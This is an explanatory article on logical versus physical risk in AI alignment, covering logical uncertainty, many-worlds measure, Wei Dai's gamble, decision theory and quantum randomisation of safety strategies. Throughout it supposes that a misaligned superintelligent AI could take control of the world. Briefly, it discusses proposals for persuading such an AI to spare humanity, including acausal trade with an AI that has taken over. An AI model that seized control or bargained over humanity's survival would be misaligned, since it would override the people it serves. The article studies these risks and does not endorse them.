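# Logical risk and logical counterfactuals in AI alignment outcomes

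## Two kinds of uncertainty and the idea of many branches

A logical risk is a risk that depends on a fact of logic or mathematics, or on something close to one, rather than on chance. The idea comes from online discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) among people who worry about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that does what its builders want. Such an AI is called *aligned*. A *misaligned* AI has goals that conflict with its builders' goals, and writers on logical risk usually have in mind one that could take control of the world.

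The difficulty of alignment may be close to a mathematical fact. If no method within human reach works on Earth, then none works on a planet just like it in a distant galaxy, or in a history where the twentieth century went differently. By contrast, whether a nuclear war breaks out depends heavily on accidents and people's moods, so a world much like ours could easily avoid a war that ours suffers. War is therefore mostly a physical risk, meaning that it happens in some histories but not in others.

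Logical risks raise two problems. Many people feel that losing everything everywhere is worse than an equally probable loss that leaves survivors somewhere, but it is unclear whether that feeling is rational. It is also unclear how to reason about a logical fact being different, since it could not have been. Several proposals for getting a misaligned AI to spare humanity depend on that kind of reasoning.

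### The same odds for different reasons

A quantum random number generator can produce a digit from 0 to 9 by measuring something like a single photon. Someone who has seen neither that digit nor the trillionth decimal digit of pi can sensibly give each a 1/10 probability of being a 7, and should then accept the same bets on either. But their uncertainty about the generator's digit is physical uncertainty, while their uncertainty about the digit of pi is logical uncertainty.

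Each digit of pi is fixed, so the claim that a particular digit is a 7 is either true or false, as Yuan (2016) observes of a much later digit in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. No one has proved that pi is normal in base ten, which would mean, among other things, that each digit appears equally often in the long run. The case for 1/10 rests on a weaker principle, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists among the marks of good reasoning. If you know nothing that bears on a mathematical claim, its probability should be the rate at which similar claims are true. About a tenth of such claims about pi are true, so this one gets a probability of 10%.

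In *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, participants debate whether the difference between uncertainty about pi and uncertainty about a coin flip matters when the odds are the same. One argues that there is a consistent world in which you made all the same observations and the coin fell the other way, but "there are no worlds with different pi". Another replies that nobody knows how to build worlds with different physics either, and that this does not stop anyone from using probability for coins.

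The sceptic has a point about betting, since a person's state of mind and the right odds may be the same in both cases. But the outcomes spread differently over places and histories. If someone in each of many worlds runs the quantum device, about a tenth of them will get a 7. If they look up the trillionth digit of pi instead, either all of them will find a 7 or none will.

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Vladimir Nesov replaces a coin toss with a digit of pi and notes that one can treat the digit's position as the random variable. Suppose the quantum device picks a position, and everyone then looks up the digit of pi at that position. Different worlds look up different positions and can get different digits, although pi is the same in all of them. The uncertainty is physical again, because chance determines which digit people look up.

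### Why probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows all of logic

Standard probability theory can handle the quantum device but not the digit of pi, as Garrabrant and his co-authors show. Let *φ* be the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that *φ* is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies *φ*, since a true mathematical claim follows from anything. The laws of probability require that if *A* implies *B*, then Pr(*A*) ≤ Pr(*B*). So a reasoner who obeys those laws and is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of *φ*. If *φ* is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so Pr(*φ*) must be 0. In either case, the theory rules out assigning *φ* a probability of 1/10.

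This is the assumption of logical omniscience, that the ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) traces complaints about the assumption back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The assumption also matters outside pure mathematics. To learn from an observation by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, a reasoner must know how probable each of its hypotheses makes that observation, and working that out can be a very long calculation.

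One traditional defence of the probability laws is that a reasoner who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But avoiding every sure loss would also require knowing all of mathematics, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell a losing bet to anyone who has not, even if the buyer has done nothing foolish.

Yuan notes a related gap in the standard theory. It describes how beliefs change when new information arrives, but not how a mathematician changes her mind after thinking for another hour and proving something. Researchers have since proposed methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims under limited computing power, but most arguments about logical risk need only the premise that 1/10 is a sensible probability for each possible value of an unexamined digit.

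### Branches and measure

People who say that outcomes "vary between worlds" usually mean the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own world, or branch, and an observer in any one branch sees only one outcome.

Branches do not all count equally. Lev Vaidman's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised 2026) describes the state of the universe as a sum of terms, one for each branch, or world. World *i* has an amplitude α*ᵢ* and a "measure of existence" of |α*ᵢ*|², and the measures of all worlds add up to 1. If textbook quantum mechanics gives outcome A a probability of 1/3 and outcome B a probability of 2/3, then both happen, and the worlds with A have a third of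 the total measure. People cannot feel the measure of their own world, so someone in a world of tiny measure sees the same brightness and feels the same weight as anyone else.

Vaidman adds the principle that we care about our successor worlds in proportion to their measures. Someone who follows it will behave much like a person who believes in one world and real chance. Where that person sees a 10% chance of disaster, the follower of Vaidman's principle sees a certain disaster in a tenth of the measure, and both should give up about the same amount to avoid it.

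The translation fails for a logical risk. If disaster depends on whether an unknown digit of pi is a 7, the answer is the same in every branch, so a believer in many worlds faces a one-in-ten chance of losing all of the measure rather than the certain loss of a tenth of it. The expected loss is still 10%, but the spread of possible losses is as wide as it can be instead of zero.

Many-worlds is far from settled. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that in a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers, 15% favoured it and 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks teach. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. Even Vaidman grants that probability is arguably the view's most serious difficulty, because if every outcome occurs, it is unclear what it means to call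 one unlikely. His rule linking probability to measure is a postulate, and attempts to derive it from more basic principles have drawn steady criticism.

The arguments about logical risk do not depend on quantum mechanics, because they also work in a big enough universe. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, assumes that space is infinite and that matter fills it fairly evenly on large scales. He adds that the early universe set each region's starting conditions more or less at random. If so, everything that could have happened here does happen somewhere, under the same laws of physics. He crudely estimates that your nearest exact copy is about 10^(10^29) metres away, far beyond the most distant visible objects, which are about 4 × 10^26 metres away. Such a universe contains Earths with the same people but different luck, and the share of them that meets a given fate can be used in place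 of quantum measure.

Tegmark's assumptions are also open to dispute, since observation can put a lower limit on the size of space but cannot show that it is infinite. Still, rejecting many-worlds does not by itself remove the question of how to weigh a loss on some Earths against a loss on all of them. Any distant Earths would have the same mathematics as ours, just as quantum branches do.

### Real risks are mixtures

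Real dangers are seldom as easy to classify as digits of pi or quantum devices. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who set out the distinction and a gamble to test it in his forum post *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, gives examples of each kind. His logical risks include the possibilities that dangerous synthetic biology is easy and that AI safety requires very difficult global coordination. His physical risks include nuclear war, a natural pandemic and an asteroid strike. They also include a second AI risk, that safety does not require very difficult coordination but we still fail to coordinate well enough, for idiosyncratic reasons.

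The total risk from AI combines logical and physical risk. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is beyond human reach, in which case every branch is lost, and that if it is within reach, a quarter of branches still fail. The total probability of loss is then 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.25) = 0.55. Of those 55 percentage points, 40 are logical and 15 are physical. Two people could agree on the 55% but disagree about the split, and they would then also disagree about how likely it is that anyone survives in at least one branch.

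A purely physical event can also come out the same way in nearly every branch. If a coin has already landed under a cup, for example, you don't know which side is up, but almost all the branches that split off from now on will agree about it. Vaidman imagines that someone forces you to play Russian roulette and lets you choose between an ordinary revolver and one fired by a quantum measurement. The quantum gun guarantees that some version of you survives, whereas with the ordinary gun there is a chance that no version dies, and so presumably a chance that every version does.

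It is unclear how much of everyday life resembles the ordinary gun. Vaidman reports a claim by the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips that even a normal coin toss splits the world. He is more cautious, and says that how often the world splits outside the laboratory is a complex question of physics. He points out that if every situation led to many worlds of sizable measure, people could not predict the near future as well as they do. It is therefore quite possible that the outcomes of some large events in the coming years, such as which company first builds a superintelligent AI, are already nearly fixed across the branches that start from today, though no one can tell what those outcomes will be.

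An event like that is close to a logical risk for someone who cares about spread, because those branches all have the same outcome. How close depends on which branches count. The trillionth digit of pi is the same in every branch. A coin under a cup lies the same way in almost every branch that starts from now, but the toss went the other way on many of Tegmark's distant Earths.

### How agents choose, and how they might trade without contact

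Many arguments in this area involve agents who predict one another. The standard example is Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly. In the best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, Omega offers you two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

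An agent that follows *causal decision theory* picks the act with the best effects. Omega has already made its prediction and no act can change it, so this agent takes both boxes and almost always leaves with $1,000.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* picks the act that would be the best news. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so this agent takes only that box and almost always gets the money.

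An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* picks the policy that looked best before it learned its situation, and sticks to it even if another act later looks better. In Newcomb's problem, it also takes only the closed box.

Updateless decision theory disagrees with causal and evidential decision theory about a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Nesov restates. Omega tosses a fair coin and, on tails, asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has come up tails, paying gains you nothing, so causal and evidential agents keep their money. The updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950 on average.

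*Acausal trade* extends this kind of reasoning to two parties who can never communicate. Each predicts what the other will do and acts on that prediction. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) discusses an example in which one civilisation cares about animal welfare and the other about beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives, each because it expects the other to do its part. Stories about such trades usually have each side simulate the other, but Critch argues that it is more efficient for each to reason about the other in the abstract. A reviewer of the post largely agreed, but doubted that formal proofs are the right model of that reasoning, and noted that an agent with little to fear from others has less reason to be nice to them. This last point matters a good deal if the prospective partner is an AI that has already taken over its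 world.

Whether a trade is worth making also depends on how much an agent values each extra unit of what it gets. Economists call the value an agent puts on an outcome *utility*. Utility is *linear* in resources if the agent values the hundredth star system as much as the first, and *diminishing* if the agent values each additional one less.

Suppose an agent must choose between a coin flip that yields 100 star systems on heads and none on tails, and a guaranteed 36. If its utility equals the number of star systems, the flip has an expected utility of 50 and the guarantee 36, so the agent takes the flip. If its utility is the square root of that number, the flip has an expected utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and the guarantee 6, so the agent takes the 36. An agent with square-root utility will give up many star systems in outcomes where it is rich in order to have some in outcomes where it would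 otherwise be poor. A linear agent will do so only if the trade raises its expected total.

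## The choice between a logical and a physical gamble

In a gamble Wei Dai posted in 2019, you choose between a logical risk and a physical risk of the same size. Omega, the near-perfect predictor from Newcomb's problem, appears in every branch that contains some version of you and makes the same offer in each. Under option A, Omega compares the trillionth digits of pi and *e* and destroys the universe if they are the same. Under option B, it uses a quantum device to generate a random digit and destroys the universe if that digit is 0. Here, "the universe" means only the branch you are in.

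Both options carry a risk of one in ten. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits match, and the device gives a 0 one time in ten. The puzzle assumes that you cannot compute the digits of pi and *e* before you answer. If you could, and they differed, A would carry no risk.

A person who cares only about what happens in her own branch has no reason to prefer either option. The options differ, as with the single digit of pi earlier, in how outcomes are spread across branches. Under A, the share of measure that survives is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 0.9 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Under B, the device returns a 0 in a tenth of the measure, so the surviving share is certain to be 0.9. The expected value is the same and the variance is zero.

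This gap exists only if there are many worlds. Suppose there are *N* separate Earths, each with its own device, instead of quantum branches. Under B, the surviving share still averages 0.9, but its variance is 0.09/*N*, and the probability of losing every Earth is 1 in 10^*N*. With one Earth, B is exactly as risky as A. With ten Earths, the chance that B destroys them all is one in ten billion, while under A it is still one in ten.

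Dai prefers B because it removes any risk of losing all the branches. He traces this intuition to his earlier post about duplicate minds, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He then asks how much more risk B could carry before the two options were equally good, and leaves the question open.

### How much extra risk B may carry

A simple model, which is not Dai's own, gives an answer. Let *x* be the share of measure that survives, and suppose you value it at *x*^*a*, where 0 < *a* ≤ 1. If *a* = 1, your utility is linear. The smaller *a* is, the faster your marginal utility diminishes. Losing everything is worth 0 and losing nothing is worth 1.

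Let *p* be the probability of loss under A and *q* the probability of loss under B.

- Under A, everything survives with probability 1 − *p* and nothing survives otherwise, so the expected utility is 1 − *p*.
- Under B, a share of 1 − *q* survives for certain, so the utility is (1 − *q*)^*a*.

You are indifferent when these are equal, that is, when 1 − *q* = (1 − *p*)^(1/*a*). The table gives the largest physical risk you would accept in place of a given logical risk.

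| Value of a surviving share *x* | Logical risk of 1% | Logical risk of 10% | Logical risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (*a* = 1) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| √*x* (*a* = 1/2) | 2% | 19% | 75% |
| *x*^(1/4) (*a* = 1/4) | 4% | 34% | 94% |

For small risks, *q* is roughly *p*/*a*, so someone with square-root utility will accept about twice the risk to make it physical rather than logical. In Dai's gamble, everyone's chance of death in every branch would rise from 10% to 19%, a large increase, in exchange for certainty that 81% of the measure survives.

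The *q* that a person would accept to escape a logical risk can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Someone who cares only that at least one branch survives would accept a *q* of 99.9% to escape a 10% logical risk. So would someone whose utility is the logarithm of the surviving share, because the logarithm falls without limit as the share approaches zero. Most people who prefer B would probably refuse that trade, which suggests that their preference for B is weaker than it would be if they cared only that at least one branch survives. Whether any value of *a* below 1 is reasonable is a separate question.

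The model also bears on which risks to work on first. The invented numbers from earlier were a 40% chance that alignment is beyond reach everywhere and, if it is not, a loss of a quarter of branches. Expected survival is then 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%. Cutting the logical risk from 40% to 33.3% would raise it to 50%, and so would cutting the physical risk from 25% to 16.7%. A person with linear utility has no preference between the two. With square-root utility, expected utility starts at 0.520 and rises to 0.577 if the logical risk is cut but to 0.548 if the physical risk is cut, so the same gain in expected survival adds about twice as much utility when it comes from reducing the logical risk.

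### Sorting the real examples

Few of Dai's examples separate logical from physical risk as cleanly as his gamble does. One way to test an example is to compare the share of branches that would survive if the fact in question were favourable with the share that would survive if it were unfavourable. Under option A, those shares are 100% and zero. The closer together the shares are, the less the risk is logical.

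His first logical risk is that AI safety requires solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning makes progress. This might be so because a superintelligent AI would have to settle questions that philosophers have not, such as which decision theory is correct. One participant in the discussion of *Even if we lose, we win*, a forum post about trade between branches, thinks it best to build an AI that can reason competently about philosophy, but adds that people are far from understanding what doing philosophy involves. Safety requires this either in every branch or in none, but branches differ in whether anyone manages it in time. A branch that happened to postpone superintelligence for two centuries might succeed. The loss is purely logical only if such branches have almost no measure.

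Dai's two examples about coordination are parts of one risk. Suppose that 2% of branches would achieve the coordination that safety needs if coordination is very difficult, and 80% would if it is not. The drop from 80% to 2% is the logical risk. The 20% of branches that fail even in the easier case do so for idiosyncratic reasons, which is Dai's physical risk. How difficult coordination is also depends on human psychology and institutions. These are products of history, so branches that split from ours last year share them, but branches that split thousands of years ago may not.

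Whether dangerous synthetic biology is easy is a question about chemistry. The laws of physics determine the answer, so it is the same wherever those laws hold, although the calculation is too long for anyone to carry out. But even an easy method causes deaths only if someone uses it, and in some branches nobody might.

The physical risks also depend partly on facts that chance does not change. Accidents and moods may determine whether a nuclear war starts, but physics determines how the climate would respond to the smoke. If no nuclear war could kill everyone, then humanity does not go extinct that way in any branch. Likewise, chance determines which viruses mutate and spread, but whether any natural virus could wipe out humanity depends on biology.

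One of Dai's readers objected that asteroid strikes are probably very highly correlated between branches. An asteroid now heading for Earth is heading for it in nearly every branch that splits off from today, although astronomers may spot it sooner in some than in others. Dai replied that the branches containing some version of you come in bundles that grew out of different starting conditions. Each bundle has its asteroids in different places, so a strike that wipes out one bundle removes only a small fraction of the branches that contain you. The reader agreed, but the reply works only for someone who cares about the distant bundles as well as the branches that share her own past.

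How much recent branches differ depends on how much of everyday luck comes from quantum events. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that all of it does. They calculate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty about an object's position makes it unclear what the object will hit next. For molecules in air or water, the uncertainty is large enough from the start. Billiard balls need about 8 collisions and bumper cars about 25. An asteroid is much heavier than a bumper car and seldom hits anything, which supports Dai's reader, but the planets' gravity can also magnify small differences over long periods.

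The two physicists begin their account of a coin toss in the nervous system, where the timing of a signal varies by about a millisecond, which they attribute to molecules jostling in the fluid around nerve cells. For a one-centimetre coin tossed at ordinary speed, a millisecond's uncertainty in the throw and the catch changes the number of spins by about half a turn, enough to change heads to tails. They offer this only as a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably neglected significant factors. If they are right, ordinary human decisions that depend on split-second timing already go differently in different branches.

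They apply the same reasoning to bets on the digits of pi, which the physicist Sean Carroll had suggested as a case of chance without quantum mechanics. They reply that anyone who knows the digits can choose positions that make such a bet unfair, so its fairness depends on people choosing positions without regard to the digits there. They attribute this independence to quantum noise, whether in a roulette wheel or in a person's neurons. Nesov's point about positions therefore applies to option A. If each Omega picked a position on a whim, A would spread its losses across branches much as B does.

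But Albrecht and Phillips set aside what they call model uncertainty, a scientist's personal judgement about which theory is true. Doubt about whether alignment is possible is mostly model uncertainty. So even if their argument is right about coins, wars and pandemics, it doesn't show that the logical half of Dai's list is physical.

Some AI risks could be almost purely physical. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* describes a case in which humanity's survival depends entirely on the random numbers that developers use to start training one AI system, and only 1% of starting points turn out well. If those numbers come from a quantum device, humanity survives in 1% of branches. If they come from ordinary software, the answer may be different, because such software usually computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. If engineers typed in the same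 seed in every branch, humanity would survive in all of them or in none, and the engineers would have unintentionally made the gamble a logical one.

### Reducing a risk that depends on a fixed fact

Nobody can make an unfavourable logical fact less likely in the way that a vaccine makes an outbreak less likely. If alignment is beyond human reach, that was already true before anyone started working on it. People can change only what they will do if the fact is unfavourable.

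Suppose again that there is a 40% chance that alignment is beyond reach, and that every branch will build a superintelligent AI regardless. Then there is a 40% chance of losing every branch. Now suppose that researchers could find convincing evidence of the difficulty, and that three quarters of branches would respond by not building the AI. There is still a 40% chance that alignment is beyond reach, but if it is, only a quarter of branches are lost. The expected loss from this source falls from 40% to 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of branches, and the chance of losing every branch falls to zero.

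In the post that contains his gamble, Dai also suggests that research on a seemingly intractable safety problem can be worth doing because it produces evidence of how hard the problem is. That evidence could include technical arguments, the amount of progress per unit of money and effort, and how pessimistic researchers sound when they talk to each other. He warns against bias in either direction, since billions of people could die unnecessarily while the world waits for a safe method it did not need. One reader doubted that a lack of progress would persuade policymakers, who had so far responded to direct arguments that the problem is hard. The reader thought slow progress had, if anything, encouraged critics of safety research.

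Like insurance, preparing for the bad case makes the good case worse. If a treaty against building superintelligence is useful only when alignment is very hard, people in every branch live with its drawbacks whether or not they need it. Square-root utility makes preparing more valuable, because the preparation helps exactly when all the branches would otherwise be lost together.

### Turning a logical risk into a physical one

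People who do not know whether a logical claim is true can still prevent it from determining the fate of every branch. Suppose exactly one of two safety strategies, S and T, works, and nobody has any idea which. If every branch adopts S, there is a 50% chance that all of them survive and a 50% chance that none does. If people let a quantum coin choose, half of the branches adopt S and half adopt T, so half survive whichever strategy works. Expected survival is 50% in both cases, but the quantum coin replaces the logical risk with a physical one.

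The coin doesn't lower expected survival here only because S and T seemed equally likely to work. Suppose instead that S has a 60% chance of being the one that works and T has a 40% chance. Adopting S everywhere gives an expected survival of 60%, with a 40% chance of total loss. The fair quantum coin still saves exactly half of the branches by measure, so expected survival falls to 50%. Someone whose utility is linear in the surviving measure should refuse the coin. With square-root utility, adopting S everywhere has an expected utility of 0.60 and the coin has √0.5, or about 0.71, so the coin is better.

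A weighted device is better still. If a share *w* of branches adopts S, there is a 0.6 probability that those branches survive and a 0.4 probability that the other 1 − *w* survive instead. Expected square-root utility is highest when *w* is about 0.69. Expected survival is then about 54%, and at least 31% of branches survive in either case. Someone with logarithmic utility would set *w* at 0.60, matching the probability that S succeeds, and someone with linear utility would set it at 1.

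Real strategies rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, since both might work or both might fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that neither does is (1 + *r*)/4, where *r* is the correlation between them. When *r* = −1, exactly one of them works, so splitting the branches between them guarantees that some branches survive. When *r* = 1, they work or fail together, so splitting doesn't change the chance that some branch survives. When *r* = 0, the chance that neither works is 25%, so splitting raises the chance that some branch survives from 50% to 75%.

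Sempere (2022), in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, uses those last two figures to argue for making important decisions by quantum measurement. He says this does not improve the odds for a person inside any one branch. He also argues that the decisions have to be large, because painting houses in quantum-random colours splits the world but leaves both halves facing the same asteroid or AI. One of his examples of a large decision is whether Open Philanthropy, a major charitable funder, should invest in the AI company OpenAI. He also considers smaller schemes, such as supplying quantum random numbers to cryptocurrency contracts and hoping that enough small differences add up. He knows of a summer programme that admitted some of its students by quantum lottery in about 2019.

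In the comments on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, one reader applies the idea to AI with deliberately ridiculous numbers. Suppose you are evenly divided between two views about whether to speed up AI research in the United States. On one view, speeding it up gives a 98% chance of catastrophe and holding back gives none. The other view reverses these risks. If every branch makes the same choice, there is a 50% chance that all of them are safe. If a quantum coin decides, half of the branches are certainly safe and the other half face a 98% risk. The overall chance of catastrophe is 49% in both cases. The reader adds that the coin makes it nearly certain that a large share of branches will suffer a catastrophe, whereas without it there is about an even chance that none will.

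The split does not have to be even. One online proposal is for AI researchers to draw a quantum random number on an agreed date. If it fell in the top 5%, they would all follow the advice of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for extreme pessimism about alignment, argue less, and act with more urgency. The proposal came from the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a post on payments between branches, and rests partly on the hope that a few surviving civilisations could rescue others.

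Suppose that either the usual plan or the pessimists' plan works, but not both. With linear utility, the 5% lottery is worth holding only if the pessimists' plan is more likely than not to be the one that works, and in that case every branch should adopt that plan. With square-root utility, the 5% lottery is worth holding if the pessimists' plan has at least a 10% chance of working, and a 1% lottery is worth holding if that chance is at least about 5%.

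### Difficulties with randomising

People may not carry out a strategy chosen by lottery. In the 60/40 case, everyone in a branch that draws T believes that S is more likely to work and will be tempted to switch. One contributor to *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* makes the general point that such a plan works only if you can carry it out even in the "bad" timeline. If half of the branches that draw T switch to S, three quarters of all branches end up with S. Expected survival rises from 50% to 55%, but if T was the right strategy, only a quarter of the branches survive instead of half. An updateless agent would stick with T, because the policy of obeying the coin looked best before the toss, but most people and governments are not updateless agents.

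Another participant in the discussion of *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* expects added randomness to make decisions slightly worse, but describes a case where taking chances helps. If saving the world takes 500 units of progress, a 1% chance of 501 units is better than a guaranteed 409. This is a good reason to try a bold plan when the safe one is sure to fail. But the bold plan improves expected survival even if there is only one world, so the example gives no reason to use a quantum coin.

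The objection that most changed Sempere's mind is that the branches may already be different enough. One commenter argued that, with so many branches, deliberate splitting is astronomically unlikely to make the difference between some branch surviving and none. According to a second comment, molecular noise affects how DNA recombines when the body makes eggs and sperm, so branches that split come to contain different people, and their societies should diverge substantially within a few hundred years at most. Sempere added both comments to the top of his post, under a note that he was no longer as excited about the idea.

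He had replied in the discussion that a catastrophe might be very hard to avoid by luck alone. For example, small accidents could in principle have prevented the industrial revolution, but it would be strange if they had. If misaligned AI is like that, natural differences between branches may hardly affect whether it arrives. Another commenter thought noise in human brains would change some crucial decisions within years. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure either effect.

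The objection is strongest against people who want at least one branch to survive. Someone with square-root utility cares about the size of the surviving share, and assigns a value of only 0.001 to survival in one branch in a million, compared with 0.71 for survival in half of them. So even if natural variation guaranteed a few surviving branches, that person could still gain a good deal from a deliberate split.

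*Even if we lose, we win* contains a similar idea in its closing notes. The same bad alignment plans might attract people in almost every timeline, so a large group of researchers could agree to pursue one plan picked by a quantum random number. A commenter doubted that the available plans together cover many more possibilities than the single plan most experts would choose. Two methods of training an AI may look different but fail for the same reason, in which case choosing randomly between them does not reduce the logical risk. Random choice would help more if one option were to not build the AI at all, since that could succeed even if every method of alignment fails.

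## Whether losing every branch at once is worse

Someone with square-root utility prefers option B in Dai's gamble because she values each additional surviving branch less than the one before. This describes her preference but doesn't justify it. On the simplest view, a branch full of good lives is worth the same no matter how many others there are, so the two options are equally bad.

### The case for indifference

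A total utilitarian ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing. If all branches are equally good, her utility is linear in the total measure of surviving branches, so she is indifferent between a logical and a physical risk of the same size. The people at risk have no reason to object, since their own odds are the same either way. If branches never interact, what happens in one doesn't affect the wellbeing of anyone in another.

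One commenter on Dai's gamble imagines two koalas in separate rooms. Either both die with probability 1/2, or one, picked at random, is certain to die. Each koala has the same chance of dying in both cases, so it is hard to see why the second would be better. The commenter then imagines a disaster that strikes humanity a hundred years from now, when the person choosing is dead and the welfare of her copies is not at stake. Dai replies that he doesn't think the welfare of copies can ever be set aside.

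Economists have debated the same question about ordinary public dangers. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, considers 1,000 people who each have a 1/1,000 chance of dying within a year. Their risks might be independent, as with heart disease, or a single event might kill all of them with probability 1/1,000. She also describes an intermediate case, a drug with a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of giving every patient a 1/100 risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one in each case, but the variance in the number of deaths is about 1 for the independent risks, 10 for the drug and 999 for the single event.

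The drug example is closer to the AI case than the koala example is, though Linnerooth-Buyer does not make the comparison. Whether a chemical causes cancer is a fixed fact, the same for every patient, but which patients fall ill still depends on luck. Uncertainty about whether alignment is achievable has the same structure.

If people care only about their own odds, and nobody else would pay to protect them, they should pay the same to remove any of these risks. Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes two reasons they might not. They may dislike large numbers of deaths, which economists usually accept as rational, although this seems to imply that a life is worth more when many other people die too. Or they may dislike having one draw decide everyone's fate, which is easier to defend ethically but is often called irrational.

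She links the dislike of a common draw to a wish for personal control, since people like to make their own draw. That wish gives no reason to prefer Dai's option B, because nobody has more control over a quantum device than over the digits of pi. Logical risk aversion therefore seems to rest mainly on a dislike of large losses. Its defenders have to explain why the last surviving branch is worth more than the others without saying that its inhabitants matter more.

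### Whether further copies add less value

Dai's own reason comes from a thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. Omega tells you that you and everyone else live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. The copies are deterministic, so they never diverge. The organisation running them is almost out of money. It can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or gamble its remaining money, with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

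The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, so the organisation, which follows a form of utilitarianism, is indifferent. Dai would keep the single copy, and he guesses that most people would too. He calls the underlying intuition "identical copy immortality", meaning that extra copies of you add little value and destroying some of them does little harm as long as one survives. He sees the same intuition when people find little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind. He admits that this intuition conflicts with the utilitarian practice of counting each individual at full value, and that he doesn't know how to resolve the conflict.

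One reader attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion, since many people would take a certain gain over a 1% chance of a gain 100 times as large. Another answered that people are cautious with money because their first $100 benefits them more than their last. Explaining caution about copies the same way would require a reason why the hundredth copy is worth less than the first. The same objection applies to branches, because calling someone "risk-averse" about them names the preference without explaining it.

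If extra copies of a happy mind add little good, extra copies of a suffering mind may add little harm. A commenter accepted this and said that torturing 50 synchronised copies of a mind was no different from torturing one. He was disagreeing with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim exists elsewhere. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom about torture but with Dai about survival needs a reason to treat happy and miserable copies differently.

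The number of copies outside the gamble also matters. Another reader imagined that somebody else was running 50 more copies whose future was secure, and thought this made indifference more reasonable. Calculations with square-root utility support his view. Without the extra copies, keeping one for certain is worth 1, and a 1% chance of keeping all 100 is worth 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. With them, the certain option is worth √51 ≈ 7.14 and the gamble about 7.12, so the certain option's advantage shrinks from 0.9 to about 0.02. The reader added that some copies will continue anyway in a large enough universe.

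The same arithmetic could undermine the case for logical risk aversion, although nobody in the exchange said so. If the universe contains many alien civilisations and you care about the total number of happy beings, all the Earths together may contribute only a small part of that total, in which case your utility is nearly linear over the part at stake. Diminishing value matters much more if you care about humanity in particular, or if the aliens are at risk too. They may well be, because a mathematical obstacle to alignment would probably affect them too.

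Another weakness of the argument from copies is that Dai's simulations stay identical forever, whereas branches drift apart. Dai says that the intuition extends only partly to quantum branches and even less to other possible worlds, and that no theory seems to explain why. If it did extend fully, people who believe in many worlds would have little reason to care about dying. Later generations will probably be different people in different branches, so the argument is strongest for people alive when the branches split and weakest for their distant descendants, who may make up most of the lives an extinction would prevent.

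Another argument for diminishing value does not depend on identical copies. One commenter on Dai's gamble wants there to be at least some humans more strongly than he wants there to be more of them. Someone could feel the same about music or science, and want them to continue somewhere even if different people carry them on in each branch. This answers the worry about valuing some lives above others, because the last branch is worth more for what it keeps in existence rather than because its lives matter more. But a total utilitarian need not accept that anything beyond the lives themselves has this kind of value.

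### Doors between worlds

The commenter who gave the koala example suspects that many such intuitions depend on "doors" between worlds. If a door connects two rooms of animals and all the animals in one room are killed, animals from the other will repopulate it, so killing all the animals in one room is much better than a 50% chance of killing all the animals in both.

A door between branches would give even a person with linear utility a reason to prefer a physical risk to a logical one, because under a physical risk the door raises the expected total as well as narrowing the spread. Suppose survivors can eventually restore half of what the other branches lost. A physical risk of 10% then removes only 5% of the total value. A logical risk of 10% still removes 10% on average, because if the fact is unfavourable there are no survivors to restore anything. The person with linear utility should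 therefore accept a physical risk of up to 20% to escape a logical risk of 10%.

Dai suggested two ways in which branches might be connected. First, the people in them might be living in simulations, from which they could escape into the larger universe that contains the computers. If versions of humanity from several branches met there and divided it up, each would get more if fewer survived. Second, surviving branches might do better in acausal trade, since whatever they had to offer would be scarcer. In either case, part of the gain could come at someone else's expense. In trade, for example, the survivors would get more because their trading partners gave up more, so a total utilitarian who counts the partners' welfare would see less benefit than someone who cares only about humanity.

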